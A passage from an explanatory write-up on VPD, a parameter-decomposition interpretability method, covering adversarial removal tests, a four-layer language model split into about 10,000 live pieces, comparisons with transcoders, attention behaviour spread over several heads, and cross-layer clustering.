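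A single weight of 10 shows how the stricter test catches this. With three inputs, the sham decomposition has three pieces of 10 and a last piece of −20, which sum to 10. Keeping only the important piece gives the correct weight of 10. But also leaving in another piece of 10 gives 20, and leaving in the piece of −20 instead gives −10.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains it on another, the two sets combined should work on both texts. In the sham decomposition, combining two sets gives a weight of 20 and the wrong output on both texts.

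The same problem affects small circuits. Given "The princess lost", the original model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers first looked for the fewest pieces that could predict "her" with everything else removed. They found six, which together gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. Of the two visible paths, one carries the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

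When a search chose which of the remaining pieces to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. The researchers then included the same kind of search while looking for the circuit, and found one with 150 pieces instead of six. The original six are real, since they correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the larger circuit, but they leave out the pieces that suppress other answers. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since adversarial removal lowers its probability to 0.443.

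Simple masking can also make a necessary layer look optional. Given "< u , v", the original model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces through which layer 1's attention writes its output at the last token cuts this to 0.015. But when every piece outside the circuit is switched off, removing the same pieces leaves the probability at almost exactly 1.

Drori's pruned circuits, which also outperformed the models they came from, failed in much the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects a large share of published work on finding circuits.

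### A language model in 9,972 pieces

The researchers applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces but did not split the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, 9,972 pieces were still live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. About 205 were active at a typical position.

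How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them stay in. None of the altered versions below includes the leftover.

| What stays in | Loss | Share of pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
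| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row matters most for interpretation because it covers the roughly 205 pieces a researcher would study. On their own, these pieces predict text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with an autoencoder at a single layer, whereas VPD replaces nearly the whole network. The comparison is rough because the two models may have used their training compute with different efficiency. Much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training is missing from these pieces.

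The pieces seem to be about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In one test, researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, the scores were similar to those for transcoders trained on each layer's output.

### The comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. It isn't obvious how to count units fairly, since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers and VPD uses two matrices for each MLP, but VPD did better under all three ways of counting they tried.

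But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's output. The researchers therefore trained a second set of transcoders on the final predictions, and VPD's lead disappeared. The table shows how much the per-layer transcoders in this set raised the loss in the three tests that separate a layer's own error from accumulated error.

| How the transcoders were trained | In the matching test | In another test |
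|---|---|---|
| Reading a stream with earlier errors in it | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Reading clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with earlier errors |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests. The best transcoders were more accurate than VPD under the conditions they had trained for, but nearly all were less accurate under other conditions. A transcoder that has always received earlier errors apparently learns to correct for them, which the original layer doesn't do. VPD is less able to make such corrections because it can only scale down pieces of the model's own weights.

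This is good evidence that the VPD pieces stay closer to what each layer does, but they are still not very accurate. When only one layer was replaced, transcoders trained for that test had less than half of VPD's error.

### More capacity, but no more pieces

Larger transcoders split their features more finely. To see whether VPD does the same, the researchers ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of pieces, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, and the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes only pieces that are active at least once in a million tokens, so it is lower than the 9,972 above.) In the transcoders, nearly every feature was in use, whatever the dictionary size.

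The researchers also compared small and large versions directly. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of the pieces had more than one close match in the largest run. The VPD result is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because pieces from different runs are generally not very similar, and a piece with no match also counts as not having split.

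When retrained from different random starts, VPD reliably finds about the same number of pieces, but not the same pieces. The average similarity between a piece and its best match in another run was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. Features of per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on layer outputs but only 0.44 when trained on final predictions, so the choice of training target seems to explain much of the gap between VPD and the higher-scoring transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

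### One attention behaviour in several heads

In most transformers, some attention heads look mainly at the previous token. In this model, the clearest case is head 1 in layer 1, which puts about 60% of its attention on that token. Other heads in the layer do the same less strongly.

VPD splits the query matrix of the whole layer at once, so a query piece can have a part in every head. The same goes for keys. In head *h*, a query piece *c* and a key piece *c*′ add

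(*x*_q · *v*_c) · (*u*_c,h · *R* *u*_c′,h) · (*x*_k · *v*_c′)

to the score between two positions, where *x*_q and *x*_k are the residual streams at those positions, and *R* is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. The first and last factors are the same for all heads, and only the middle one differs. A single pair of pieces can therefore drive several heads at once, each to a different degree.

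One such pair explains the previous-token behaviour. Its two pieces are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and in several heads they raise the score most at short distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head where it had been high, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

The imagined copying mechanism made of parts of three heads would look like this in a real model. The ablation is the important evidence. The fact that most pieces have weights in every head is weak evidence, because the method doesn't confine a piece to one head.

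Spreading the behaviour over several small heads may let the model copy more information than one head could. To check this, the researchers compared what the heads read and found that it overlapped little more than random matrices do, and sometimes less. They consider this weak support for the idea that the heads carry different information.

The same query piece also helps direct attention to the last boundary in the text. It does this together with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. A third behaviour, linking verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", is mostly in one head, with a small share in another, so some attention behaviours do nearly fit within a single attention head.

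### How far the decomposition can be trusted

VPD trains pieces to withstand adversarial removal, but only to a limited extent. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversarial search for different numbers of steps and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, removing pieces that VPD classifies as unimportant makes the model far worse than uniform guessing.

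The researchers don't expect complete robustness, because superposition adds noise, and they can't say how much robustness is enough. They suggest testing whether the decomposition withstands the removals that someone would actually make when studying or editing the model. That standard is sensible for practical work, but it gives up some of the original promise, because if some combinations of unneeded pieces matter, explanations of single texts may not add up to an explanation of the whole model.

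Scale is another limit. The model is tiny by current standards, and the network that predicts the importance values has eight times as many parameters, about 540 million judging by its published dimensions.

Splitting the weights leaves the nonlinear functions between them unchanged, which creates a further gap where pieces interact. Suppose two pieces feed a ReLU neuron, one contributing 3 and the other −2, so the neuron outputs 1. The paper's attribution method multiplies each contribution by its gradient, which gives the first piece a score of 3. But removing that piece lowers the output by only 1, because the ReLU stops it from going below 0. The graphs show which pieces influence which, but nobody could run them to compute the output.

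A list of pieces would explain little if thousands of them interacted in every neuron. A first, crude measurement suggests that most pairs barely interact, though a few pieces interact with almost everything. Layer 1's MLP has unusually many interactions, which the researchers think may mean the decomposition went wrong there. That layer also has the fewest live pieces, 848 compared with 3,709 in layer 0.

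### Joining pieces across layers

Each VPD piece belongs to one matrix, so a mechanism that spans two layers is always split into several pieces at first. APD's vectors could cover the whole network, but the researchers gave this up in SPD to save memory. They knew which pieces belonged together in the toy networks, but for the language model they wrote a clustering algorithm to group them.

The algorithm looks for the grouping with the shortest description. Every time a group is active, it costs

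log₂(*k*) + α · (number of pieces in the group),

where *k* is the number of groups. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging two pieces that are always active together saves a name. Merging two that rarely coincide means describing both whenever either is active.

A higher value of the constant α means pieces must be active together more often before they merge. With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, two equally common pieces merge if each is active at least half of the time that the other is. At α = 60, that share rises to about 90%. The researchers didn't tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single pieces were already fairly easy to interpret.

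One group in the language model has one piece in layer 1's value matrix and two in layer 2's, all important mainly on opening angle brackets. The group crosses layers, though being active on the same tokens doesn't prove that the pieces do one job. The algorithm also compares pieces only at the same position in the text, so it could miss an induction circuit, whose two halves may work at different positions.

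Cases A and B show what grouping can and can't do. In case A, each layer needs two pieces, one that reads *x* and one that writes the layer's share of the output. All four pieces are important exactly when *x* is positive, so the algorithm would merge them into one group. This would correctly identify one unit split 60 to 40 between two known layers.

Case B, where layer 2 computes ReLU(*m* − 1), also needs four pieces. If nothing else uses *m*, all four are important exactly when *x* is above 1, so they would also form one group. Grouping by activity alone therefore can't distinguish shared work from successive steps.

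The pieces inside the group can distinguish the two cases, because layer 2's first piece reads *x* in case A and *m* in case B. If layer 2 only amplifies layer 1's output, it reads the direction of that output. A cross-layer transcoder loses this information when it merges the layers into a single feature that reads only at layer 1.

VPD is also unlikely to skip *m*. If one piece of layer 1 wrote directly to the output direction, a second piece would have to cancel it, because the real layer 1 writes nothing there. Removing only the second piece would change the output, so both would count as important, and the loss would go up.

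No experiment has tested VPD on these two cases. The 100-function networks resemble case A, and SPD handled versions with two and three layers. The closest thing to case B is the bracket circuit in the language model, where a layer 2 query piece used to find opening brackets gets much of its input from the output of layer 1's attention. The two layers therefore seem to work at least partly in series.

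### Where the method fits among the five levels

Gauderis and colleagues left parameter decomposition out of their scheme, and VPD was published a month before the scheme, so the placement below comes from neither paper.

Together, the pieces satisfy Level 2 with no error, because each weight matrix equals the sum of its pieces and the leftover. The same holds for each head, since the parts of the query pieces that belong to one head sum to that head's query matrix.

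An exact sum is easy to achieve, though, and even the lookup table has one. VPD's pieces are informative because training selects them by their effect on the final output, which is the condition for Level 3. The explanation of a single prediction also satisfies only Level 3, because it keeps a few pieces and only has to match the output. In case B at *x* = 0.5, layer 1 writes *m* = 0.5, but the output is 0 with or without it. VPD would therefore call layer 1's pieces unimportant and leave out a value that the model computes.

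So VPD combines the matching rule of Level 2 with the selection rule of Level 3. It matches the original more strictly than any transcoder does, yet it still revealed one attention behaviour spread over several heads. This is evidence against Gauderis and colleagues' claim that the matching rule hides mechanisms that cross components. Unlike VPD, per-layer transcoders are usually trained alone, without regard to the rest of the model. This suggests that training parts in isolation hides such mechanisms more than matching the original does.

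Strict matching also keeps the pieces traceable. Each piece belongs to a known matrix and has a direction it reads and a direction it writes, so a researcher can edit it in the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its writing direction so that the model would predict "o" next and produce a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. The researchers had also picked the task because it looked easy.

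The argument about isolation is stronger for heads than for layers. VPD produces units that span layers only after clustering, and a researcher could group the features of per-layer transcoders in the same way. VPD's advantage across layers is that it defines importance the same way in each one, by whether removing a piece changes the output.

Even for heads, comparing VPD with transcoders doesn't show the effect of training the parts together, because the methods differ in many other ways. A fairer test would run VPD twice on the same model, once unchanged and once with each head's matrices split separately and judged only by that head's output. If only the second run missed the previous-token pair, the likely cause would be treating each head in isolation.
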